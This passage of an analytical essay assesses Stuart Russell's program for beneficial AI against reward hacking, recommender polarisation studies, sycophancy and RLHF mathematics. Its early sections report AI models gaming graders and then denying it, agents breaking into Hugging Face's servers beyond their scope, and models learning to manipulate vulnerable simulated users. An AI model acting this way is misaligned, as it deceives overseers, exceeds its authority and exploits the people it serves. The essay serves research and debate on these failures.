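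The comparisons between models before and after reinforcement learning support this, as does the history of the Hugging Face agents. OpenAI's models had been exploiting one of its internal systems for over two months while training continued, according to Rogero, and training may have strengthened the behaviour. But outsiders usually can't see what a company's training rewarded. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they could not tell how much of the gaming came from exploits that training had reinforced and how much from the general style of reasoning that such training produces.

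Another possibility is that the model takes the score to be the task. A test with a visible grader resembles a puzzle in which any route to a high score is fair, especially if the task is itself about hacking. Thaman found that models with readable reasoning explicitly justified 72 per cent of their exploits, typically by presenting the shortcut as an efficient way to get the job done. When AISI asked the models it tested about their cheating, they called it wrong less than half the time. They may have been covering it up, but AISI raises the possibility that they misunderstood the rules.

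Misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation, because a clear instruction only sometimes stops the gaming. When Nishimura-Gasparian and his co-authors told models not to use the exploit being measured, gaming fell almost to zero in the sales setting but much less in the coding settings. Misunderstanding also can't explain o3's ten answers of "no", or the agents that recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and did it anyway.

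Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who has worked at CHAI, rejects the assumption that a reward function gives a system its goal. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the change to a network's weights after an attempt is

Δw = α × R × ∇ log p(attempt)

Here p(attempt) is the probability the network assigned to the attempt it made, and the gradient ∇ log p is the direction that moves the weights to make that attempt more likely. The learning rate α and the reward R only set how far to move them. Doubling the reward has the same effect on this update as doubling the learning rate, and the network need never receive the reward as an input. Turner therefore thinks of reward as shaping a system's habits. A model could come to care about its score, but training it on a score does not show that it does.

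Rogero gives an example that fits Turner's view well. OpenAI trained a model with a reward meant to produce a "Nerdy" personality. The reward happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and later models kept bringing them up. These models had picked up a habit, and it would be odd to say that they mentioned goblins because they wanted reward. When o3 searches for an answer key that isn't there, it may also be acting out of habit, since the search cannot improve its score.

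Anthropic's experiments with "inoculation prompting" are further evidence for this view. Models that learned to game their training tasks also became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that gaming was acceptable reduced these side effects. The reward was the same either way, so if reward simply installed a goal, a sentence in the prompt should have made little difference. Rogero cautions that the technique has gaps and that nobody understands very well why it works.

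Other evidence suggests that some models do come to aim at the score. In an experiment that Rogero describes, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, fine-tuned o3 on assumptions about what users and developers preferred and what the grading program rewarded. They then tested whether o3 followed the grader or the people when the two conflicted. It strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training went on. If o3 were only following a fixed habit, its behaviour would not obviously change when its information about the grader changed.

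None of the explanations easily accounts for the Hugging Face agents' behavior. To satisfy a scorer, they planned for days, divided up the work and changed their approach when something failed, so "habit" seems too weak a word. Yet some of them deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which an agent concerned only with its own score would not do. Wijk and his co-authors mention that OpenAI had trained its agents to cooperate in some circumstances, so the agents may have combined learned tendencies to work together and to satisfy the scorer.

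Russell's account fits what happens in training fairly well. Developers used scores that left something out, and optimisation exploited the gap. Closing such gaps also helps. When Thaman protected the grader's files and checked each step of the work, the average rate of exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the models completed about as many tasks as before. The account fits less well what happens after training, when a user plainly asks for the right thing and the model does something else. Shah's worry about systems that learn an unintended goal is closer to these cases, although the training score was often flawed in them too.

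This matters for the program's remedy, because o3 already had a good idea of what the user wanted. In an assistance game, that knowledge would be enough to change the robot's behaviour, because the robot's only objective is to satisfy the person. o3's training did not guarantee that it would have that objective, and more information about the user's preferences would not have given it that objective.

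### The common-sense reply

Mitchell and Leslie doubted that a highly intelligent machine would make Midas-type errors, since general intelligence would bring common sense. The o3 result is some evidence against this, because the model's output correctly identified that its plan was not what the user wanted, but this didn't determine what it did. METR knows of only one human tester who gamed a task on the same tests in the way the models do, even though it pays testers more for better scores. It adds that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and that a few used them.

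Mitchell and Leslie's view also implies that gaming should become rarer as models become more capable, while Russell's argument suggests that it should become more common. The studies don't consistently show either trend. Models of similar ability game at very different rates, and the lowest rates seem to result from how developers trained those models rather than from the automatic improvement that Mitchell expected.

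Mitchell could answer that none of these models is generally intelligent. This claim gets harder to argue as the models improve, but the Hugging Face agents give it some support. They were skilled enough to break into a company's servers, but they did it largely to deceive a check that did not exist. Leslie might say the same about them.

The harm so far has also been much smaller than in Russell's examples. METR described the cheating it saw in 2025 as relatively benign. The attack on Hugging Face was much more serious, but nobody has reported that it hurt anyone. A model might game a test and still refuse to do something monstrous for a score. The Hugging Face investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done anything worse.

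## Systems that flatter users or change what they want

Social media is Russell's main example of harm that fixed objectives have already caused. In his 2020 slides, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, he described maximising clicks as "modifying people to be more predictable" and said that the outcome gets worse as the AI gets better.

An invented example shows how an algorithm could get more clicks by changing what a user wants. Suppose someone with mixed political views clicks on 30 per cent of political posts from either side, while a committed partisan clicks on 60 per cent of posts from their own side. An algorithm that doesn't change the first person's views can't get above 30 per cent with them. Suppose also that 20 one-sided posts would turn that person into a partisan, but they would click on only 20 per cent of those posts. The algorithm would lose two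 clicks over the 20 posts and make them up within the next seven. An algorithm that maximised only the next click would never show the one-sided posts, because they get fewer clicks at first.

Russell's claim conflates three processes. The first is selection, in which the algorithm shows people what they already tend to click on. The second is influence, in which the posts change people's moods or beliefs as a side effect. The third is strategic change, in which the algorithm alters people's preferences because this earns more clicks later. Only strategic change is distinctive to Russell's account.

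### What the algorithm selects

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, and the other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users rated all the tweets in a random order. (CHAI funded the study.)

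The algorithm chose tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents than the chronological ones, each by 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary), and angrier by 0.47. Users liked the algorithm's tweets very slightly more overall (by 0.06) but liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so on politics at least, it held their attention with tweets they said they liked less.

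A newer study found a similar mismatch. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that researchers surveyed 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) about their personal values. X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them, apparently because people reply to posts that annoy them.

These results support Russell's broader point that clicks are a poor stand-in for what people want. But asking people what they want has problems too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by users' stated preferences, the feed became less angry and less partisan, mostly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The pool held only about twenty tweets per person, so a real platform might do better. Still, a system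 that learned preferences this way could easily give people a more comfortable echo chamber.

### What feeds do to people

To measure a feed's influence, researchers have to change the feed and see whether its users change. Two teams did this with Meta's cooperation around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithm's ordering with a chronological one. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) showed users fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid X users to stay on one type of feed.

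Other researchers have used browser extensions to re-rank posts without a platform's help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a project led from CHAI, Stray, Baker and colleagues tried five rankings meant to bring people together or inform them.

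All five teams measured affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party), often using a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Sample and length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological order on Facebook and Instagram | More than 20,000 users on each platform, three months in 2020 | No significant change in polarisation, with a sample large enough to detect about 0.03 standard deviations |
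| Nyhan and colleagues | Like-minded sources cut to 36.2 per cent of what users saw on Facebook, against 53.7 per cent in the control group | 23,377 users, three months in 2020 | No measurable change in eight political attitudes; the data rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on or off | 4,965 users, seven weeks in 2023 | Switching it on moved views on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction; switching it off did nothing detectable; neither changed polarisation |
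| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts on X | 1,256 users, one week in 2024 | Warmth towards the other party rose by 2.1 degrees with fewer such posts and fell by 2.5 with more |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X | 9,386 users, six months in 2024–25 | Polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations on average; the gap in warmth between the parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees |

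The posts people see clearly influence them, though not by much. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that the effects they found equal roughly three years of the long-run rise in American polarisation. Participants reported anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale while reading feeds with fewer hostile posts, and about 5 points higher while reading feeds with extra hostile posts. The team found no significant difference after the experiment, so the effect on mood was probably short-lived.

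The null results from Meta are harder to interpret. They are good evidence that changing one person's feed for three months does little, but the experiments didn't change everyone else's feed. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, people may learn to write more of them, and a chronological feed will then contain them too. Switching an algorithm off may also fail to undo its effects. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and their evidence suggests that users keep following such accounts after they switch it off. This is the best evidence of a lasting change in what people choose to read. But the researchers measured the increase in following activists in only 556 participants, who had all been using the chronological feed beforehand and may have differed from other users in ways the researchers couldn't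 measure.

The direction of the change also only partly fits Russell's account. An algorithm that made people predictable by making them extreme should push each user towards the nearest extreme. But X's algorithm gave Democrats a larger share of conservative posts too, although Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift in opinion. Nyhan and colleagues measured how extreme people's views were and found no effect. None of the five experiments tested whether users' clicks became easier to predict.

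Social media is also unlikely to be the main cause of American polarisation. Affective polarisation was rising long before these platforms existed, and the economist Levi Boxell and his colleagues found that between 1996 and 2012 polarisation grew most in the groups least likely to be online. This doesn't rule out a smaller contribution since then.

### Does changing people pay?

An algorithm changes its users strategically only if it gains from the change and makes the change for that reason. The evidence that it gains is mixed. In the study by Piccardi and colleagues, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones, and moving them up or down had no significant effect on how much people used X. When Stray and colleagues tested less divisive rankings, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but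 rose by 0.32 minutes on X. If polarising people were very profitable, reversing it should have reduced use by more than this. However, neither experiment changed feeds on phones, and a platform might gain from a change in its users only over several years.

The second condition depends on what the algorithm optimises. In April 2023, according to Milli and colleagues, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of response to each tweet, such as whether the user would reply to it or linger on it for two minutes. Ranking tweets by such predictions favours a click today over several next month. The algorithm could still polarise people, but only if divisive tweets got a response straight away.

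However, the company's choice of algorithm could still favor long-term effects on users. Platforms often test different versions of an algorithm on their users and keep the one that brings more of them back. If one version happened to change people in a way that made them return, the company would tend to keep it, even though nobody had planned the change and the algorithm was designed only to get the next click. This would be a form of strategic change, since the company would have kept the version because its effect on people benefited the company. But the tests would have to run long enough for users to change.

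*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) offers another explanation, which needs no such selection. It describes a mathematical model of news rankings that move an item up when people click on it, and assumes that people with extreme views engage more actively than others. If the platform gives extra weight to active engagement and personalises its rankings, users end up reading more extreme and more polarised news. Experiments with hundreds of participants also tested the mechanism. In this explanation, a vocal minority distorts what everyone sees, and making users more predictable does not benefit the ranking.

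In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), the program's own researchers Carroll, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and Dragan argued that a recommender trained to maximise engagement over a long period has a direct incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. They also showed in simulated users that penalising such shifts could prevent them while still producing engagement. By the following year, CHAI's *Progress Report* described recommenders as "already causing preventable harms". The experiments support this for some harms, but they don't establish that the incentive to shift preferences caused them.

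### Flattery in language models

A chatbot trained on people's approval can go wrong in a similar way by becoming sycophantic, which means telling users what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A reward model learns from people's choices between answers, and people like to be agreed with. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined a set of these choices and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Someone with a mistaken belief may also fail to recognize that a correction is the better answer. Training then makes agreement more likely, because the reward model's score doesn't distinguish whether an answer pleased the user by helping or by flattering them.

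OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because its other test results were good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version.

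This is close to Russell's prediction about fixed objectives, since OpenAI added a plausible measure of satisfaction and got a model that served people worse. But it had changed several things at once, so its explanation is an informed diagnosis rather than an experimental result.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-like conversations and travel booking. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the rest normally. Adding safety training or filtering out bad answers helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler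 in others. The experiment shows that training on feedback can teach models to exploit users' weaknesses, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how often real users would reward such behaviour or whether it would change them.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on real people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did, including in cases that involved deception or harm. In experiments with more than 1,600 participants, people who got sycophantic answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated those answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again.

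That last finding matters for Russell's argument because it means a company that trains for approval or return visits has little commercial reason to remove the flattery. But the experiments measured attitudes soon after people read the answers, and these may fade, as moods did on X. No one showed that the models flattered people in order to change them, either. Flattery earns approval at once, so training would favour it even if it didn't change the user's preferences.

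Russell was therefore right that optimising for clicks or approval distorts what systems do, and partly right that this changes the people who use them. There is much weaker evidence that systems have caused lasting changes in users because those changes increased clicks or approval. A direct test would train one system only on users' immediate responses and another on the same users' responses over many months, then check whether the second accepted less approval early on to make people easier to please later. A platform could run this experiment, but few ethics boards would approve it because, if Russell is right, it would change participants' preferences for the platform's benefit.

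## Learning human preferences

Clicks and thumbs-up ratings capture only part of what people want, and Russell doubted that a designer could write down a score that captured all of it. He proposed that machines learn people's preferences instead, and he expected buyers to pay for machines that did. In *Human Compatible*, he wrote that there were "strong economic incentives" to develop systems that defer to people and gradually adapt to what they want, because these systems could do much more than those with fixed objectives.

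Russell had already made the commercial argument in his January 2017 slides, where he applied it even to "subintelligent systems" and asked whether all mistakes in labelling photographs are equally serious. Software trained to make as few mistakes as possible treats them all alike, although labelling a person as an animal is much worse than confusing two breeds of dog. *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* predicted that personal digital assistants would probably become a significant market "before the end of the decade", or by about 2020, and that an assistant that quickly adapted to its owner would have obvious benefits. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa were selling widely by then, but they adapted to their owners only in minor ways.

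### How comparisons become a reward

RLHF is the closest that developers have come to learning preferences on a large scale. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, set out the standard mathematics. Suppose a rater compares two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. The reward model gives them scores r_A and r_B, and predicts the rater's choice by

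P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

If the scores are equal, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is one half. If A's score is higher by 2, it is about 0.88. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten to every score would not change the predictions.

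The developer then trains the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the probability that the model gives to each answer, and π_ref is the probability that it gave before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two have moved apart, and β sets how heavily to penalise the movement. As Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, note, the best solution is well known:

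π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × exp(r/β)

Suppose that 60 per cent of raters prefer A. The reward model fits this with a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the language model was equally likely to give either answer before training, and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by exp((ln 1.5)/0.1), which is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. The trained model therefore gives A about 98 per cent of the time, even though 40 per cent of raters preferred B.

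The result depends heavily on β:

| Raters who prefer A | Model gives A if β = 1 | If β = 0.1 | If β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 75% | 75% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

With no penalty, the best solution is to give the top-scoring answer every time, even if only 51 per cent of raters preferred it. Researchers call this preference collapse. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), preference collapse disproportionately affects groups that are underrepresented in the preference data. Developers may stop training before the model reaches that solution, so real models may be less extreme.

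Xiao and colleagues attribute the problem to the starting model instead. Even if β is 1 and the reward model is perfect, training multiplies the odds the model started with. A model that gave A 20 per cent of the time will end up giving it 27 per cent of the time, even though most raters prefer A. The team replaced the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the best solution reproduces the raters' split whatever the starting model. In tests on two small language models, this brought the models' answers 29 and 41 per cent closer to the reward model's preferences, on the team's own measure.

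Reproducing the split would not necessarily serve people better, though. If 60 per cent of users want A, a model that always gives A satisfies 60 per cent of them. A model that gives A to a random 60 per cent of users and B to the rest satisfies 52 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). To do better than 60 per cent, the model has to find out which answer each user wants, as the program recommended.

Collapse is also harmless, or even useful, when one answer is right. If 40 per cent of raters choose an answer that contains a mistake, nobody would want the model to repeat the mistake 40 per cent of the time. But the Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish this case from a real difference in taste. It gives a gap of 0.41 whether everyone slightly prefers A and sometimes picks B by accident, or 40 per cent of people firmly want B.

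### RLHF against the program's version

The program proposes a machine that learns from the behaviour of the person it serves. In RLHF, most of the evidence about preferences has traditionally come from paid raters, who compare answers to prompts that other people wrote. A rater may not know why someone wrote a prompt or what that person already knows. Companies also collect ratings from users, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o, but they normally pool these ratings to train one model for everyone.

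Raters also usually compare conversations that differ only in the assistant's last message, as *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-wrote, points out. If a message is slightly annoying now but saves the user an hour later, the rater never sees the benefit. Raters can also be fooled into approving unhelpful answers, so training may reward deception. In an assistance game, fooling the person doesn't increase the machine's reward, because that reward depends on what the person actually wants.

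Another difference is that RLHF does its learning before release, while the program's machine keeps learning as it works. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer A, a long answer, to B, a short one. The machine starts with odds of 1.5 to 1 that its user wants A. The user then cuts two paragraphs from a draft, which people who want short answers do three times as often as people who want long ones. The odds fall to 0.5 to 1, which means a two-thirds chance that this user wants B.

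A language model may well switch to short answers in the same situation. It can learn a great deal about a person from a few sentences, far more than the robots in the program's early papers could. But its reward model has not changed, and its design does not require it to weigh the evidence by Bayes' rule. It adapts because people in its training text adapted to each other, or because raters liked answers that fitted the conversation.

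The two approaches also represent preferences differently. A standard reward model gives each answer to a prompt a single score for everyone. In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagined a separate preference model for each person on Earth, and each machine would treat its predictions as uncertain and incomplete. He thought this was feasible because Facebook already maintained more than two billion individual profiles.

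RLHF follows the program in one important way. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell argued against simply having a person give a robot numerical rewards, partly because people can't put accurate numbers on what they value. Comparisons are easier, since a rater only has to say which answer is better. He also argued that a person who presses a reward button is supplying evidence about their preferences rather than the reward itself. The first half of RLHF treats ratings as evidence from which to infer a reward. The second half then maximises the inferred score, as in the standard model.

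Even the first half makes a simplifying assumption about human error. In Russell's example, a machine that assumed a chess player was rational would infer from a losing move that the player wanted to lose. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this by allowing for mistakes, but it treats them as random slips that become rarer as the gap in quality grows. If raters consistently make the mistake of choosing flattering answers, the model will treat that mistake as a preference.

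### Raters who disagree

Raters often disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) puts agreement between raters at 63 to 73 per cent across three well-known sets of comparisons from Anthropic and OpenAI, where two people choosing at random would agree half the time. The paper attributes most of the disagreement to genuine differences in preference. PRISM, a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries, gives this some support. According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), it showed that preferences about how AI should behave are subjective and depend on context.

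*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that many ratings reflect no real preference because people may make up answers to difficult questions about values on the spot. It proposes checking whether each rater's attitudes are consistent before trying to personalise a model to them. If someone picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday for no reason, a reward model fitted to that person would mostly learn noise. Invented answers and genuine differences both lower agreement, so the agreement figures can't settle this dispute.

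Developers often discard disagreement between raters before training starts. When several people rate the same pair of answers, standard methods record only the majority's choice, according to *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026). A vote of three to two then looks the same as a vote of five to nothing. Recording the proportions preserves more information, but the reward model still represents a divided vote as a small gap between two scores, which could also mean that everyone finds the answers about equally good.

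Researchers have proposed several ways to keep more of this information. One gives each rater their own level of consistency, k_i, which is high for careful raters and near zero for careless ones. The prediction for rater i then becomes σ(k_i × (r_A − r_B)). But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that this reduces all the differences between raters to a single number that stays the same in every context. If every k_i is positive, the method also implies that everyone prefers the same answer and that some people are just worse at picking it. Other methods in the review let the reward itself depend on information about the rater.

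*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) comes closer to the program's idea. Its method learns a small set of shared "preference directions" from many people's comparisons, without needing to know who made which comparison. It then uses these directions to fit a model to an individual user. For example, one direction might run from brief to thorough and another from blunt to gentle. The method only has to find a new user's position on each direction, which should take far fewer comparisons than learning that person's preferences from scratch. An earlier method required raters' identities during training, which is a problem if a company has promised them anonymity.

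These methods come closer to representing many individuals instead of one average person, but they don't necessarily produce a machine that keeps learning from the person it serves. *Hidden Consensus* adds that a method can account for diverse raters and still select a single answer as the target, even when several are acceptable.

### Memory and other kinds of help

Commercial assistants have moved towards run-time learning mainly by storing text. OpenAI introduced a memory feature for ChatGPT in 2024 and extended it in 2025 to draw on a user's past conversations. If a user mentions that they are vegetarian, the software can add this to the model's input weeks later when they ask for a recipe. An assistant with this feature is quite close to the one Russell expected people to want. It also learns from the person using it, whereas RLHF mostly learns from other people.

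A saved note such as "Prefers short answers" doesn't assign a probability to the preference or record whether the user stated it once in a hurry or has repeated it for a year. A language model can consider these details if the notes include them, but it isn't guaranteed to. Subscribers also pay for more than memory. They may care more about whether an assistant can write working code than about how well it knows them, so the market's growth is only weak evidence for Russell's claim about why it would grow.

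Other researchers have tried to make assistants helpful without learning the user's goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to leave people with as many options as possible. The method takes a person's existing code, finds the longest stretch of upcoming text that a language model can predict well enough, and trains the assistant to write that stretch and then stop. The assistant fills in routine code and leaves the hard-to-predict decisions to the person.

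The coding assistant's developers chose empowerment as its training objective, an alternative to preference learning that the program partly anticipated. Russell had written that a machine in an assistance game would take "empowering" actions even if it knew nothing about what people want. In the program's theory, though, this behaviour follows from the machine's uncertainty and doesn't have to be chosen as an objective.

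### Written rules of conduct

Companies increasingly write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024, and Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The Model Spec puts OpenAI's own rules before the instructions of the business using the model, and generally puts the business's instructions before the user's. Anthropic's constitution has a few absolute prohibitions but relies mostly on explaining values and the reasons for them.

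Anthropic has its models use the constitution to write example conversations and rank possible answers for training. OpenAI has trained reasoning models to recall its safety rules and reason about them before answering, and has used another model to grade the results against the rules. Both companies can judge an answer by whether it follows a written document instead of by whether a rater prefers it.

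The companies write objectives down, and these come from their own staff rather than from the behaviour of the person using the model. This conflicts with the program less than it seems to, because Russell's claim that people can't specify objectives completely was about formal objectives that a machine would pursue exactly. The constitution isn't meant to be one. An instruction to respect a user's autonomy, for example, doesn't define autonomy or specify how much it matters compared with the user's health. The model has to interpret the instruction using what it learned from human writing.

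In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to consider users' immediate wants, their ultimate goals, and the unstated standards an answer should meet. This is an instruction to infer preferences at run time, so Anthropic has come fairly close to giving the machine the principles that Russell wrote for designers. The approach works only if training makes the model follow the document. If the grader misjudges an answer, training will reinforce the mistake, just as it would with a reward model.

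Written rules do support one of the program's more unusual forecasts. In *Moral Philosophy Will Become Part of the Tech Industry*, Russell predicted that moral philosophy would become "a key industry sector" because machines would need to understand human values. Amanda Askell, who led the writing of Anthropic's constitution, is a philosopher. But one example from one company doesn't show that moral philosophy has become an industry sector, and Russell expected the values to come from the record of what people do rather than from written rules.

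### The return of fixed objectives

RL on checkable rewards departs more clearly from the program, because the score doesn't depend on anyone's preferences once the developer has written the test. *Diffusion Reward Models* treats it as an exception to the usual reliance on learned rewards, limited to subjects where a correct answer exists. That exception covers some of the most valuable uses of language models, including mathematics and much of programming.

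Companies rarely publish how they divide post-training (all training after pretraining) among methods. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, lists preferences as one source of supervision alongside demonstrations, critiques, automatic checkers and teacher models, but gives no proportions.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described the training of its 2025 reasoning model R1 in unusual detail. An early stage of reinforcement learning used rewards that a program could compute, with no preference scores. A later stage ran for 1,700 steps and used preference scores only in the last 400, because DeepSeek had found that training on them for longer led to reward hacking. Another DeepSeek model, rather than people, compared the answers used to train the helpfulness score. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2 describes computed rewards for reasoning and agent tasks, and for other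 tasks a model that judges answers against criteria specific to each prompt.

The number of steps is a crude measure, because a short final stage can change a model's manner a lot. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) explains that when a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, reinforcement learning mostly shifts probability between answers the model could already give. Four hundred steps might therefore be enough to make a model polite if it could already give polite answers. The reports cover only one company, but they show that a developer can build a strong model while using human comparisons for only a small part of its training.

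Developers have brought back fixed objectives, only some of them in settings where the program would allow it. Russell accepted the standard model of fixed objectives where people can specify everything relevant within the machine's "scope of action". An answer key for an algebra problem comes close to meeting that condition if the machine can do nothing except write an answer. A test suite does not meet it if the machine can also edit the tests or reach other computers, as cases of machines gaming such rewards have shown.

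The return of fixed objectives also complicates Russell's economic forecast. A business that buys a coding agent wants software that works, and passing tests is an easily checked approximation of that, so buyers pay for progress on a fixed objective as well as for progress in learning preferences. The two aren't entirely separate, because a program can pass every test and still not be what the customer wanted. But customers seem willing to accept a fairly shallow understanding of their preferences if the agent is capable enough.

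### Are preferences the right target?

Some researchers think that both RLHF and the program aim at the wrong thing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences represent human values poorly. It proposes that AI systems follow standards appropriate to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone affected negotiate those standards.

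Part of their case is that people can't always rank their options. Suppose someone is choosing between a job near their parents and a better one abroad, and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, an extra £100 a year for either job should make them prefer it. It usually doesn't, which suggests that the jobs are hard to compare rather than equally good. A reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and any number is larger than, smaller than or equal to any other.

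A defender of the program could reply that Russell's idea of a preference is much broader than a choice between two chatbot answers. In *Human Compatible*, Russell asks readers to imagine watching two films, each showing a complete future life, and saying which they prefer. Someone who cares about fairness or about how an assistant ought to behave can weigh those concerns when choosing. People's views are also an obvious source of standards for a social role.

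This answers the complaint that preferences leave out values, but not the one about ranking. The film test allows a person only to prefer one life or be indifferent, and the person choosing between jobs may do neither. Russell acknowledges that preference is an idealisation that fails to match reality in several ways, but assumes for now that it is a reasonable one. It probably is reasonable for short answers and meeting times, but it is much harder to defend for whole lives, which are the subject of the program's first principle.

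The program could keep its idea of uncertainty without that assumption. A machine could be unsure which standards apply to its role, just as it could be unsure what one person prefers, and could learn about those standards from the people affected. The written rules for today's language models resemble the standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, but the companies that sell the models decide what the rules contain.

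## Explicit uncertainty about the objective

The program's most distinctive recommendation was that a machine should represent its uncertainty about what a person wants as explicit probabilities, keep updating them, and act on them.

In his 2022 essay, Russell explained why information about preferences has to reach the machine at run time. A designer can average over the possible preferences and give the machine the result as a fixed objective, but only if the machine can never learn more about what people want. In April 2022, Russell and CHAI's staff listed a second characteristic alongside this run-time flow of information: the machine has no fixed, known objective, either chosen by its designers or embedded in the machine itself.

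### How averaging removes uncertainty

Suppose someone asks an assistant to book a trip to Leeds. They want either the cheapest trip or the fastest one, and the assistant considers these equally likely. The trips are worth this much to them:

| Booking | If they want the cheapest | If they want the fastest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Flight | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Train | 6 | 6 | 6 |

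If the assistant has to book immediately, it should choose the train. A second assistant that had only the last column, and didn't know there were two kinds of traveller, would make the same choice, so storing the probabilities doesn't help in this situation.

Now suppose the assistant can ask the traveller a question, which takes 1 off the value of the trip because it uses the traveller's time and patience. The first assistant expects to find out which trip is worth 10, so asking is worth 9 and it asks. The second assistant would book the train whatever the answer, because the values in the last column don't depend on what the traveller says. By its calculation, asking would only lose 1, so it doesn't ask. Averaging therefore leaves the traveller 3 worse off.

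The run-time criterion is quite loose on its own. A washing machine with a temperature dial and any chatbot that reads a message both meet it, because they receive information about their users' preferences while serving them. But the washing machine has no explicit uncertainty about its objective, because nothing in it represents the possibility that the owner turned the dial too far.

### Four things that resemble it

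Language models involve several other kinds of uncertainty, which are easy to confuse with uncertainty about what the user wants.

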